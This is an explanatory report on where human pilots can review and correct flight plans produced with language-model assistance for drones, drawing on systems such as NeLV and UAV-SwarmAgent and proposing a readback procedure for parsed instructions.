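# Pilot Oversight of LLM-Assisted Drone Flight Planning: Where Pilots Intervene and Whether They Catch Errors

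## The planning pipeline, the pilot's role and what counts as catching an error

In LLM-assisted flight planning, a large language model (LLM), a program that interprets and produces text, helps turn a pilot's plain-language request into a flight plan for a drone. The pilot is the person responsible for the flight and is usually on the ground. The pilot types a sentence instead of placing waypoints on a map or filling in forms, as conventional planning tools require. Designers of these systems usually promise that the pilot can inspect the result and change it. A checkpoint is any point in planning or flight where the pilot sees an output and can accept, edit or reject it.

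Language models appeal for flight planning partly because pilots are scarce. Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, cite US figures for March 2025 of more than one million registered drones and 427,335 certified remote pilots, and they see language models as a way for one pilot to handle several aircraft. But this makes oversight harder, because each additional aircraft leaves the pilot less attention for each plan.

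### From one sentence to five aircraft

A demonstration of the NeLV system begins with a pilot asking to check all forests near Purdue University, in Indiana, within 5 km. The parser, the component that extracts places, limits and tasks from an instruction, identifies "Purdue University" as the reference point, "forests" as the target and 5,000 metres as the radius. The pilot had not mentioned how many aircraft were available, so the first draft of the plan had one. The pilot then typed that there were five, and the draft changed. A search of OpenStreetMap, a free public map database, supplies the locations of the forests. The pilot did not specify the centre of the circle, which the demonstration places at Purdue University Airport. "Near Purdue University" could also mean near the middle of the campus, and a different centre can bring in different forests.

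Next comes the route, the ordered list of places the aircraft will visit. OR-Tools, an open-source optimisation library, divided the forested land into five sectors and gave each drone a route through one of them. In its general form the route planner looks for the list of places v₁ … v_N with the lowest total of

α · L(vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁) − (1 − α) · R(vᵢ₊₁)

over all legs. L is the cost of a leg (fuel, wind, traffic), R is the value of visiting the next place, and α sets the balance between them. Only routes that complete the mission within the limits on fuel, range or time qualify. When none does, the algorithm that Yuan and colleagues published outputs a direct line from start to finish, which a pilot could easily take for a pleasantly simple plan.

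The path is the route with the waypoints between those places filled in. The system finds it with particle swarm optimisation, which generates many candidate paths at random and moves them, round by round, towards the best ones found so far. Each candidate gets a score, β_c · Φ + β_f · F, where Φ measures how badly the path violates constraints such as closed airspace and F measures its distance, time and risk. The designers make β_c much larger than β_f, so paths with violations normally score worse. But these paths are only penalised, not ruled out, and the weights are adjustable. For the forest patrol, Yuan and colleagues judged weather, airspace and terrain risks negligible at such short range and low altitude, and the paths were the same as the routes. A pilot might question the judgement about airspace, since all five aircraft leave from an airport.

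The trajectory adds take-off, landing and task manoeuvres, and is what the autopilot flies. The trajectory matters because the aircraft, the Windracers ULTRA, is a fixed-wing machine of up to 510 kg that needs a runway and cannot hover. The software looks up the runways, builds one circuit of waypoints for departure and another for arrival, and adds circles over a target if the mission needs them. In the forest case, the take-off pattern followed a northeast–southwest runway and the landing pattern a nearly east–west one, to keep the five aircraft apart. In flight, the autopilot follows the waypoints while a safety pilot monitors position, fuel and engine readings and can intervene.

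All this comes from a demonstration in a position paper. The demonstration shows that the stages fit together, but it isn't evidence that pilots supervise them well.

### Which stages use a language model

In the forest patrol, the LLM does the parsing and conventional algorithms handle every later stage. Yuan and colleagues chose this split because they found general-purpose models of the GPT-4o generation (2024) not capable enough for those later stages. Models have improved greatly since, yet several designs from 2026 keep a similar division. *ARIES-Mission2* (2026) uses a vision-language model to find the targets and conventional optimisers to order the route, with the stated aim of avoiding weaknesses in geometric reasoning. In *PEACE* (2026), the model plans with a fixed set of actions that people can inspect, and a separate executor carries out the plan. *Selective Agentic Recovery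 for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (2026) calls a remote model only to help with recovery during a mission, and local software verifies the outputs it accepts.

In their survey *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, Han, Quan and colleagues (2026) similarly allow a model to translate an instruction into waypoints, forbidden regions and priorities, but require geometry, control and safety software to produce or verify the final path. Some general support for this caution comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in February that leading systems still struggled to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

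Some systems put the model closer to the controls. The most useful counts come from *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025), which classified 74 research papers and 56 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Large Language Model-Assisted UAV Operations and Communications* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still cites that study for the division of work between research and practice.

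| Use of the LLM | Papers | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing the instruction | 33.8% | 51.8% |
| Reasoning and planning for one drone | 39.2% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning and planning for several drones | 14.9% | 14.3% |
| Generating control logic and commands | 36.5% | 71.4% |
| Model built into the flight control system | 5.4% | 10.7% |

The rows overlap because one system can use a model for several tasks. The planning rows include both models that only break a mission into subtasks and models that work out a path, so 39% is not the share of papers in which an LLM works out the flight path.

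The fourth row is the worrying one for anyone building checkpoints, because a model that writes autopilot commands straight from a request may leave no separate route or path for the pilot to check. The 52 developers whom Chen and colleagues surveyed gave command generation an average maturity of 2.51 out of 5, compared with 2.89 for parsing, and rated only planning for several drones lower. Twenty-one of the 52 had started a project that combined an LLM with a drone, and four of those 21 had fully deployed one. The table therefore shows what people study and prototype, and is a poor guide to what flies commercially.

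### Four kinds of planning error

Han and colleagues point out that a failure can occur before any trajectory exists, for instance when a model invents a constraint or ignores a battery limit. The kind of failure affects who might find it.

An unsafe plan puts the aircraft or other people at risk. Yuan and colleagues also planned a relocation from New York to Los Angeles, with refuelling stops. Their planner permits any leg up to 876 km, the range of an 80-litre tank at 10.95 km per litre. This limit leaves out the fuel for take-off and landing, which they estimate at about 10 litres per leg. The planner would therefore permit an 850 km leg, which needs about 78 litres for the cruise and 10 more for take-off and landing, more than the tank holds.

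A plan is rule-breaking if it violates an aviation rule, whether or not it endangers anyone. For a delivery flight from Indianapolis to Purdue, the same group set the weights to favour a short distance over avoiding weather and restricted airspace. If a path planned that way enters a zone that requires clearance from air traffic control and the pilot has none, the plan breaks a rule even if no other aircraft is nearby.

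A plan can also be safe and legal but not what the pilot meant. Yuan and colleagues' parser extracts only the kinds of information its designers listed in advance. If the pilot enters "this is an urgent medicine delivery", the parser leaves out the urgency, so the route planner doesn't account for it.

A merely inferior plan completes the mission, but is clearly worse than an available alternative. In the *ARIES-Mission2* comparison, routes totalled 79.66 km for the baseline that relied on the model alone, 69 km for human experts and 62.43 km for the version with conventional optimisers. The model-only routes were thus 28% longer than the optimised ones. The experts' routes were about 10% longer than the optimised ones, which suggests that a pilot who judges a route by eye will accept some unnecessary distance. Whether that matters depends on the mission. Emami and colleagues describe an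 earlier system, UAV-VLA, whose routes were slightly longer than those of expert operators but took less than a sixth of the time to produce, a trade-off that could be worthwhile in a search for survivors.

One plan can be wrong in several of these ways at once, but the distinction is still useful in practice. A validator (software that tests a plan against rules, a map or a simulation) can check fuel and airspace if it has the right numbers, but it cannot check whether the plan matches what the pilot intended. An inferior plan is hard for anyone to spot without a second plan to compare it with.

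### What a pilot has to do to catch one

To catch an error at a checkpoint, the pilot must notice the fault, understand it, have a control that can correct it, and use that control in time.

Pilots notice a fault most easily when it is on the screen. In the one-drone draft of the forest patrol, a reader could see the wrong number. The urgent medicine case is harder because every item on display is correct, and the pilot has to notice that something is missing. Pilots also can't see a fuel shortfall on a map that shows only the route.

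A pilot may notice that a familiar wood is missing from all five routes without knowing why. The radius may be too short, the map database may lack the wood, or the optimiser may have dropped it. A pilot who guesses the wrong cause and drags a waypoint to the wood fixes this flight but leaves the fault in place for the next. A pilot may also mistake a bend around controlled airspace for an error and straighten it, making a sound route break the rules.

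The third step depends on what the designers built. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a relocation route through airports with snowstorms. The pilot may know what is wrong, but typing a request to avoid the snow does not help because the parser has no category for it, so the pilot has to exclude the airports by hand. If the only options were "accept" and "reject", the pilot could stop this plan but not repair it, and a pilot in a hurry might accept it.

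The last obstacle is time, and pilots have the least of it during flight. The ULTRA cruises at about 40 metres per second, so it flies from the centre of the 5 km circle to the edge in roughly two minutes. If a pilot takes half a minute to work out what is wrong and another half minute to move a waypoint, the drone travels about 2.4 km in that time. Pilots have more time before take-off, though forecasts go out of date and air traffic clearances have time limits.

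Asking pilots only whether they saw the fault therefore tests just the first step in catching an error. The error is caught when the plan goes forward without it, or when no plan goes forward.

### Consent, exception and how to keep score

Designers also have to decide what happens when the pilot does nothing. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after the person approves, so the five drones stay on the ground until the pilot presses "accept". Under management by exception, the machine acts unless the person stops it, so the drones leave on schedule unless the pilot objects. If the pilot is distracted, management by consent delays the flight, while management by exception lets it go ahead unchecked. Consent doesn't prove that anyone checked the plan, since a pilot can press "accept" without reading it. One system can use both, with consent for the plan before take-off and exception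 once the autopilot is following it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of an alarm, despite evidence against it. A pilot who reads a snow warning for an airport and still approves a route through there because the planner recommended it shows this bias. So does a pilot who watches a drone drift off its path and waits because no alarm has sounded. A pilot who never had the evidence also misses the error, but not because of automation bias. Better information on the screen will help that pilot but may do little for the other two.

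A builder can judge whether a checkpoint works by its catch rate, which is the share of faulty plans it stops or corrects, and its false rejections, which are sound plans it rejects. Neither measure means much alone, since a pilot who rejects every plan has a perfect catch rate but also rejects every sound plan. Both measures require someone to know beforehand which plans are faulty. Evaluators usually arrange this with seeded errors, which are faults put into plans on purpose to see whether reviewers find them.

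The literature on LLM-made flight plans is thin on this point. Yuan and colleagues write that pilots can intervene at any stage, and Emami and colleagues call human oversight "indispensable", but both claims are about design. An interface study that Emami and colleagues summarise comes closer to a measurement. Operators in that study could accept, reject or modify flight instructions from a model, and they approved about 90% of them. That rate doesn't show how many faulty instructions they caught. If 10 of 100 instructions are faulty, operators approve 90% whether they reject exactly those 10 or approve all 10 and reject 10 sound ones.

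Many studies have not yet made even the simpler comparison between giving instructions in words and planning by hand. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), which turns one instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones, lists a comparison with manual waypoint planning as its next step. Han and colleagues ask that future benchmarks test the burden that approval places on people. No known trial has seeded errors in flight plans made with an LLM and counted how many the pilots caught, so most evidence on pilots' performance comes from older planning aids and related tasks.

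## Choosing where the pilot must approve or can edit the plan

The designer of an LLM-assisted planner must decide where the software stops and waits for the pilot. Each stop gives the pilot another chance to catch an error, but it takes time, and a pilot who faces many stops may start clicking through them without checking. NeLV, the Purdue University system behind the forest patrol, stops after almost every stage. Yuan and colleagues describe its screens and buttons in enough detail to work out which errors a pilot could catch at each stop.

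### NeLV's checkpoints, stage by stage

The pilot plans the flight in a chat window and, before typing, picks a mode for short, medium or long range. The pilot must also specify the type of aircraft so that the right aviation rules apply. The language model has no part in these choices, so the pilot can't rely on it to notice a wrong one.

When the pilot presses Send, the software adds its own standing instructions to the message and passes both to the parser, a small language model called Phi-4-mini-Instruct. The parser returns a flight plan in words, which the pilot can change by sending another message. In the delivery demonstration, the pilot first asked for a stop at a pharmacy and then added a supermarket. After each message, the model processes the whole conversation again and generates a new reply. Correcting one item could therefore change another, so the pilot should reread the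 whole plan after each correction. Once satisfied, the pilot presses Plan Route.

The route appears in the same message panel, and what the pilot can change depends on the mission. For the relocation from New York to Los Angeles, the software displayed the feasible routes and by default chose one that balanced distance against cost. The pilot switched the setting to "cheapest" and got a different route. For the delivery, the planner looks for a well-rated pharmacy and supermarket that keep the route short. Its data list 54 pharmacies and 234 supermarkets in Indianapolis alone, or 12,636 possible pairs. That is too many to show usefully on a screen, so although the pilot can judge whether the chosen shops are acceptable, they can hardly tell whether a better pair exists.

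Plan Path adds the waypoints between the stops. In the delivery case, the map now also shows town boundaries, a heat map of weather risk and blue circles for airspace that requires clearance. The pilot accepted the route before seeing any of this. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether the pilot can adjust the planner's weights for distance, weather and airspace from the chat window.

Upload Path sends the path to Mission Control, the ground software for the Windracers aircraft. There the pilot can delete a waypoint, drag it on the map or type in a new latitude, longitude or altitude. The take-off and landing circuits are added to the path at about this point, but the published account is inconsistent about the order. According to the system outline, the control platform turns the uploaded path into a trajectory, but according to the description of that step, the software builds the trajectory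 before uploading it. Neither version includes a button for approving the finished trajectory.

Such a button would be useful because edits can add errors as well as remove them. The standard take-off circuit is a kidney-shaped loop in which the aircraft can wait for air traffic control clearance. The position of one waypoint keeps the aircraft from flying over the active runway. A pilot who drags that waypoint to make the loop tidier could send the aircraft over the runway.

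The safety pilot who monitors the flight can also change the waypoints or take over. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether this is the same person who typed the request. If it isn't, the safety pilot could see whether the aircraft follows its waypoints, but might not know what the flight was for and so might not recognise a wrong destination.

### What a click proves

It is unclear whether NeLV enforces the order of these steps. In one passage, Yuan and colleagues describe a pilot who accepts the text plan and presses Plan Route, accepts the route and presses Plan Path, then approves the path and presses Upload Path. In another, they write that pilots can use any of the three buttons "at any point during the interaction". The path planner needs a route, so the route must be calculated first, but neither passage describes a requirement that the pilot look at it before pressing Plan Path.

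When buttons are always available, the pilot can also upload an outdated plan. Suppose the path for the five-aircraft patrol is on the screen and the pilot types that one aircraft is out of service. The model changes the text plan to four aircraft, and the pilot presses Upload Path. Unless the software clears the old path or blocks the button, the plan for five aircraft goes to Mission Control. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether the software does either. A designer can prevent this mistake by disabling the later buttons whenever the request changes, until the pilot has planned again.

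Clicking "accept" doesn't prove that the pilot read the plan. In NeLV, the click is even weaker evidence because it both accepts one stage and starts the next, so a pilot who only wants to see the path must first accept the route. A separate approval button would distinguish approving the route from wanting to see the path. Three clicks within four seconds show that nobody read the plan, but three clicks over two minutes may only mean that the pilot was distracted. Designers could also ask the pilot to type in a detail, such as the number of aircraft, but the pilot could answer that from memory without looking at the route.

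Yuan and colleagues write on their project page that the three demonstrations "validate" NeLV, but they report no trial with pilots and no count of errors made or caught. In their paper's conclusion, they state that NeLV reduces pilot workload, but they did not measure workload.

### Five levels, from parser to autopilot

NeLV has many checkpoints partly because it has many separate components. Yuan and colleagues expect the language model to take over these components one by one. They set out five levels of automation, with NeLV at Level 1.

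| Level | What the model outputs | Who or what does the rest | Output the pilot may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parser | Start, end and places to visit | Route planner, path planner, control platform, safety pilot | None |
| 2. Route planner | Route | Path planner, control platform, safety pilot | The places and limits taken from the request |
| 3. Path planner | Path | Control platform, safety pilot | The route as a separate step |
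| 4. Executor | Trajectory | Safety pilot | The path before take-off and landing are added |
| 5. Autopilot | Actions, with explanations | Nobody, unless the model asks for help | The complete trajectory before the flight |

The last column is an inference, because Yuan and colleagues name only the final output of each level. The losses add up from one level to the next unless the designer keeps the earlier outputs.

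At Level 2, the pilot can no longer check the model's priority directly. One example request asks the aircraft to proceed as quickly as possible because the pilot needs it soon. The model has to infer that time matters most and then choose a route. If it favours cheap fuel instead, the pilot sees a list of airports but no field showing that the priority was lowest cost. At Level 1, the relocation pilot could see this setting and change it.

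At Level 3 the model must also choose altitudes and work out which aviation rules apply, given the aircraft's type and weight and the time of day. A pilot who sees only the finished path cannot tell which rules the model applied. At Level 4 the model also designs the take-off and landing patterns. Yuan and colleagues warn that a model must not instruct a fixed-wing aircraft to take off vertically, because the aircraft would crash. A pilot could spot that instruction more easily in a separate take-off plan than among dozens of waypoints.

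At Level 5, the pilot's chance to intervene depends on the model's judgement that something is wrong. The model decides what to do during the flight and calls on map, air traffic and control services rather than moving the control surfaces itself. When conditions become complex, it should report to the supervising pilot and request help or hand over control. After a bird strike, for example, it would steady the aircraft, check its systems and request that the pilot step in "if warranted".

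### What to keep when stages merge

Merging stages can still leave a pilot something to inspect. In *PEACE*, a single language model call produces the whole plan as a structured list of actions. Software checks the list, and a plan that breaks the required format or a mission rule either fails or triggers a limited number of new attempts. A designer could also show the list to a pilot before execution. However, the pilot's approval can go out of date. If a target moves between planning and execution, the system responds only once an action fails.

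In a test mission from *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), a single prompt tells a language model to build an L-shaped mission of three waypoints, send it to the aircraft, start it and monitor it until it finishes. A safety layer can refuse commands on their way to the autopilot, but the prompt includes no pause for a person to review the route. If the model turned east first instead of north, a pilot would see the mistake on a map in a second or two. Because the prompt already separates sending the mission from starting it, a designer could hold back the start until the pilot approves.

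Separate stages may also produce better plans, at least with weaker models. *Chat with UAV* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used one LLM agent to plan a drone's task and another to carry it out. A single combined agent succeeded about as often on simple tasks but did worse on complex ones. The system ran on ERNIE-4.0, an older model, and current models may cope better with both jobs at once. Designers who separate the stages only for performance may therefore merge them when the model improves, although the pilot would still need the intermediate outputs.

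To approve or edit the plan, a pilot needs four things. A record of the request should list the places, limits and priorities, and mark any value the software filled in itself. The route should show the stops in order, along with the alternatives when there are few enough to compare. The path should include altitudes and the restrictions the software checked. The trajectory should be shown exactly as the aircraft will receive it.

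The next stage must also use these outputs. A model could produce a trajectory in one step and then write a summary of the route for the pilot. Editing that summary would not change the flight, and the summary might not match the trajectory. A builder can test for this by moving a stop in the displayed route and checking whether the trajectory changes.

An early prototype of *UAV-SwarmAgent* shows how the routes a pilot sees can differ from the routes the drones fly. The language model wrote the code that allocated routes and sent out the drones. One model silently rescaled the waypoint coordinates before dispatch, which shifted every route. A map drawn before the rescaling would still have looked correct. The developers then moved route allocation and dispatch into a fixed tool that the model can call but not rewrite.

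### One look before launch and one after the flight

In the finished system, the operator (the paper's word for the person in charge) types a request that doesn't name a location, such as to check the houses because one might be on fire. The software marks up to 15 places to inspect on an old aerial map and shows them to the operator as an overlay. It then divides the places among the drones and sends the drones out. During the flight, a small vision-language model checks the camera images, and the operator receives those that seem to show the incident.

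*UAV-SwarmAgent* identifies the overlay and the reported images as the two places where an operator can catch an error, but it does not state that dispatch waits for approval. If dispatch doesn't wait, the operator manages by exception and has to notice a missing house and stop the mission while the software proceeds.

The developers ran 255 simulated missions with three commercial models, and the drones found the incident in 244 of them (95.7%). A mission counted as a success if at least one reported image showed the incident. House fires made up 210 of the missions, and seven of those failed (about 3%). The other four failures all came from the 15 vehicle-collision missions. That sample is small, but the overall rate is a poor guide to how often vehicle-collision missions succeed.

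Five of the 11 failures arose in planning, because the model placed no waypoint near the incident. The overlay could have revealed only these five. The operator would not have known where the fire was, but could have noticed a house without a waypoint or, in a collision search, a road junction without one. To notice the missing waypoint at a house, the operator would have had to compare the waypoints with the map one by one, and the old map would have had to show the house. The limit of 15 waypoints didn't cause these failures, since those missions used at most 12. A prompt asking for more waypoints might therefore prevent some of them without human review.

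In the other six failures, a drone flew over the incident but the image checker did not report it. The routes were good, so the overlay would have looked fine. The review after the flight would not have helped either, because the operator receives only the images that score above a threshold. To catch such a miss, the operator would need at least one image of every house, including houses with no image above the threshold.

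The median mission produced 37 reported images, many of them false alarms. In the median house-fire mission, 68% of the reported images showed the fire, so a batch of 37 would contain about 12 that didn't. The figure was lowest for wildfires, at 57%, and highest for oil spills, at 95%. Many of the images also overlap. Each covers about 170 metres of ground, and the software checks a new one every 16 metres, so the same roof can appear in about ten images in a row. Grouping overlapping images would spare the operator much repetition. A higher threshold would also shorten the list, but could cause more misses like the six above.

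The simulations had no human participants, so they show which errors were present but not how many an operator would have caught. The incidents were synthetic, the simulated drones faced no wind or obstacles, and the developers chose the image checker's questions and thresholds using the same maps they used for the test. The developers' planned comparison with manual waypoint planning will also measure error detection.

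### Every stage, once at the end, or only when the software asks

The step-by-step form of NeLV comes close to requiring approval at every stage. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) uses one final approval, and the drones set out only after the operator explicitly confirms the plan. If the operator rejects the plan, for instance because of a sudden gust that the software doesn't know about, the software adds the objection as a constraint and plans again. Han and colleagues recommend that the software request approval when safety, privacy or regulation is at stake. None of these groups measured the same pilots under different arrangements, so the designs can be compared only by how they work.

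Approval at every stage interrupts the pilot most. A pilot who checks the text plan, route, path and trajectory of ten missions makes 40 decisions. One final approval per mission reduces that to ten, but each decision is harder because the pilot has to compare the request, stops, airspace and runway circuits together. The work therefore falls by less than the number of decisions, unless the pilot checks less. Stepping in only when the software asks takes the least work while requests are rare, but a pilot who hasn't followed the planning has to understand the mission from scratch each time.

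The delay depends on the pilot's availability and reading time. In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, planning and the simulated flight and image checks together took a median of 135 to 180 seconds, depending on the model. With a single approval, the pilot can do something else while the software plans. If the software stops several times, the pilot has to stay at the screen or planning waits until they return. Every rejection also adds another round of planning.

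Wang and colleagues found weak evidence that people mind such waits. They asked 20 people with a background in drones or robots to choose between clips of their LLM system and clips of a conventional ground station. Participants preferred the LLM system in 55 of 100 choices, but favored the conventional station 13 to 11 on complex tasks that needed extra tools such as obstacle avoidance. Wang and colleagues attribute the LLM system's weaker results on long tasks partly to delays from the language model. However, participants didn't plan flights or look for errors, and a difference of two choices could easily be chance.

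The strongest argument for early approval is that later corrections take more work. Suppose a pilot asks for a patrol within 5 km but meant 3. While the plan is still text, one more message fixes it. At a final approval, the same correction requires a new route, path and trajectory, and the pilot has to review all three again. After takeoff, it requires changing the plans of five aircraft in flight.

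A pilot who approves a plan early may not yet have the necessary information. NeLV's delivery pilot accepts the stops before the weather map appears. If there is a storm over one of those stops, such as the supermarket, the pilot has to go back and undo the approval. Han and colleagues similarly note that planning in stages may work less well when decisions about tasks, resources and trajectories depend strongly on one another. A designer can ease the problem of early approval by showing a rough weather forecast with the route, or by treating approval of the route as provisional until the path is ready.

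The swarm simulations allow a rough estimate of how much time an early check saves. *UAV-SwarmAgent* forecasts a flight of about 393 seconds with three drones, and the software took a median of 152 seconds with the Gemini model, so repeating a mission would take about 545 seconds. Planning failed in five of 255 missions. If checking the overlay prevented all five failures, it would save an average of about 11 seconds per mission. An operator who studies the overlay for half a minute would therefore lose time overall. The check can still be worthwhile, because the main danger of missing a house is an undetected fire, and the operator might never learn that the mission needed repeating.

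A more basic limitation of approval on request is that software can prompt the pilot only about problems it detects. A path that enters one of NeLV's blue circles without clearance is a good reason for a prompt, and a program can check for it reliably if its airspace data are right. But NeLV's parser drops the urgency of a medicine delivery without detecting that anything is missing, so the omission would not trigger a prompt. The house left without a waypoint is a similar undetected error. If the pilot has learned to expect a prompt when something is wrong, the lack of one may even make these plans look safer than they are.

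For most missions, these considerations favour two compulsory approvals, one for the text plan and one for the finished trajectory. Only the pilot knows what the request meant, and a misunderstanding is easiest to fix before the software has planned anything. The trajectory needs approval because it is what the aircraft will fly, including any waypoints the pilot has moved. Between these approvals, the pilot should be able to open and edit the route and the path, but the software needs to stop there only for specific reasons, such as missing clearance or a choice between routes with very different costs. A cross-country relocation with many refuelling stops and no hurry could also justify a compulsory stop at the route. In an urgent search, the designer might put both approvals on one screen, with the request beside the trajectory, so the pilot can compare them before the drones leave.

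## Checking what the model took from the pilot's instruction

A misunderstanding that the pilot misses in the text plan affects everything that follows. Yuan and colleagues call the parser the most fundamental component of NeLV because every later stage works from what it extracts. Suppose a pilot wants five aircraft to search the forests and the parser records one. The route planner can still find the shortest tour for one aircraft, the path planner can keep it out of closed airspace, and the trajectory can use the right runway, so checking fuel or airspace would not reveal the error. But the search would take several times as long as the pilot intended, a delay that matters if one of the forests is on fire.

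### Assumed values and dropped words

When NeLV assumes one aircraft, the draft plan shows that number. A pilot who checks the draft against the original message finds no contradiction, because the message contained no number. The assumption would be correct for a pilot who owns only one aircraft. To catch it when it is wrong, the pilot has to compare the plan with what they meant, including details they left out of the message.

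Other assumptions are harder to recognise. A pilot who wants the cheapest long-distance route has to notice that NeLV defaults to a balanced setting, which they may not have thought about. In the delivery demonstration, the software makes the aircraft circle at each shop, about 300 metres above the ground, to represent cargo handling. A pilot who expected a landing or a parachute drop would have to spot the difference. The shop ratings come from a Yelp dataset that doesn't update in real time, so the chosen pharmacy may have closed, and a good rating doesn't show whether it stocks the medicine.

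When the system drops part of an instruction, such as "this is an urgent medicine delivery", nothing on the screen shows the omission. The pilot has to go back through the request and check what each phrase changed in the plan. A chat reply can make the omission harder to notice, since a language model can write that it understands the urgency even when the route planner receives only the start, the end and the stops. Repeating the sentence more forcefully doesn't change the route, so the pilot has to find another way to get a fast one.

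Yuan and colleagues give the example of a pilot who asks to arrive before the airport closes. The parser can pass on "airport closing" as a preset label, and the software looks up the closing time later, during route planning. A pilot who sees only the label can confirm that the software registered a deadline, but can't check which airport it looked up or what closing time it found.

### How often parsers misread drone instructions

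NeLV's three demonstrations are too few to give an error rate for its parser. The most relevant newer test is in *PEACE*, which gave a simulated drone 108 plain-language instructions, from simple take-offs to object searches and multi-step missions. The model planned most reliably when a number in the instruction matched a number in a command, as in "Fly to position x=3, y=4, z=3". It also broke shapes into waypoints correctly when the instruction gave the shape and its side length. *PEACE* calls these results preliminary and describes patterns of behaviour without giving error rates.

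Pilots often give imprecise instructions. One of the ten test missions in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* calls for a survey of sixteen waypoints covering "roughly 120 metres either side of home", with a pause of "a few seconds" at each. The model has to turn both phrases into numbers. Two seconds and six seconds would both fit the instruction, but two may be too short for the camera.

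*MultiUAV-Plat* (2026) is much larger, with 1,500 plain-language tasks for several drones and 9,396 hidden checks, or about six per task. But it tests whole missions, so a failed check could result from a misread instruction or a poor decision later. Han and colleagues want benchmarks to test whether a plan has the right meaning as well as whether the aircraft can execute it. They also warn that the smaller models that fit on board a drone handle complex instructions less well. For now, a builder who needs a parsing error rate has to measure it on requests from the pilots who will use the system.

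### A procedure for reading the request back

When an air traffic controller gives a clearance by radio, the pilot repeats it so that the controller can correct a mishearing. Planning software can likewise restate the pilot's request so that the pilot can correct a misinterpretation. This is a design proposal based on the errors described above, and no known trial has measured how many errors pilots would catch with it.

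1. The software lists every value that it will send to the route planner. It should print these values from the planner's actual input. A summary written by the language model could mention an urgency that the planner never receives.

2. Beside each value, the software shows the words it came from or marks the value as assumed. It also marks values it has changed. In *PEACE*, for example, a safety layer moves an altitude outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, so the drone may fly lower than the pilot asked.

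3. The software lists the words that changed nothing. It can find them by deleting one phrase at a time, parsing the request again and comparing the values. If they stay the same without "this is an urgent medicine delivery", the phrase had no effect. The test needs settings that make the model give the same answer to the same text. It will also flag harmless repetition, and the designer can filter out words such as "please".

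4. The software asks about an ambiguity if the possible answers would lead to different plans. It doesn't need to ask whether "Purdue" means "Purdue University" if both lead to the same airport.

5. The software puts every place on a map, with any search radius drawn around it. A pilot who typed 5 km but meant 3 will find "5 km, stated" in the list and may well accept it. The circle on the map gives them another chance to notice.

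After each correction, the software repeats these steps and highlights every value that changed, including any that the pilot had already accepted.

The questions should also cover which requirements the pilot would relax if the request is impossible. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) deals with systems that turn an instruction into formal requirements about what must be true and when. If no flight can satisfy all the requirements, the software can relax one of them. But when the conflict comes from a vague or misread instruction, the smallest relaxation may be the wrong one. For example, the software might weaken an essential part of the task when the pilot would have accepted a later arrival.

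### A medicine flight from request to corrected readback

Suppose a pilot types, "Take this from Indianapolis to Purdue University before the airport closes. This is an urgent medicine delivery." In this invented example, the parser has the same preset fields and balanced route default as NeLV, plus the readback.

| Item | First readback | Basis | Corrected readback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Indianapolis Airport | Assumed from "Indianapolis" | Unchanged |
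| Destination | Purdue University Airport | Assumed from "Purdue University" | Unchanged |
| Number of aircraft | 1 | Assumed | Unchanged |
| Latest arrival | Before the airport closes | Stated, but without an airport or a time | 22:00 at Purdue University Airport |
| Priority | Balanced | Assumed | Fastest |
| If no route arrives in time | Nothing set | Not in the request | Stop and ask the pilot |
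| Words with no effect | "urgent medicine delivery" | No matching field | "medicine" |

The map shows the destination at the airport, not on the campus. The pilot does not move it, because a courier is waiting there. The software prompts the pilot to choose which airport's closing time applies, and the pilot selects the destination airport. The software then looks up the closing time, in this case 22:00, and displays it.

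The last row shows that "urgent" had no effect. Another message wouldn't help, so the readback has to offer a control that does, in this case the priority setting. The pilot changes it to "fastest", which should affect the choice of route but not the airspace restrictions. "Medicine" still has no effect after the correction. The pilot can ignore this if the medicine only has to arrive quickly, but if it has to stay cold, the pilot now knows that the planner won't account for that and can arrange a cooled container before take-off.

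### When people edit a model's plan

The best evidence on whether people find such errors comes from outside aviation. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) analysed results from 248 people who completed six simulated everyday tasks online with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model. Of these, 121 could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the assistant's plan before it ran, while the others had to use the plan as it was. The researchers then scored each plan from 1 to 5. Each range in the table covers two groups who could edit the plan, one of which could also check each action as the assistant carried it out.

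| Task | Original plan | Plan after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Alarm setting | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Flight booking | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

Editing clearly improved only the currency plan. That plan put two exchanges into one step, although the assistant can perform only one action per step. It failed every time it was left unedited. Splitting the step would have fixed it, and a tutorial had explained the rule, but participants who could edit the plan still completed both exchanges in only 10% to 13% of cases. Among participants who couldn't edit it, 11% to 20% said they distrusted it. The other flawed plans are weaker evidence of misplaced trust, because the unedited credit card plan still led to the right result in 72% to 78% of cases.

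A pilot with an urgent delivery is in much the same position as these participants. The currency plan reads well, and only someone who remembers how the assistant executes a step can see that it will fail. The pilot likewise needs to know which fields the parser has. This is a good reason for the software to list the words it didn't use instead of relying on the pilot's memory of a tutorial.

Editing lowered the quality of all three plans that had been perfect. For the alarm, correct results fell from 95% to 75% among participants who left execution to the assistant. He et al. had already excluded four people who produced more than three low-quality plans, so the full harm may have been slightly greater. People may see an edit button and assume that something needs editing. Some participants asked for an undo function, which a readback should have too. A readback that lets the pilot change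 one value at a time also limits the damage an edit can do, compared with one that opens the whole plan as free text.

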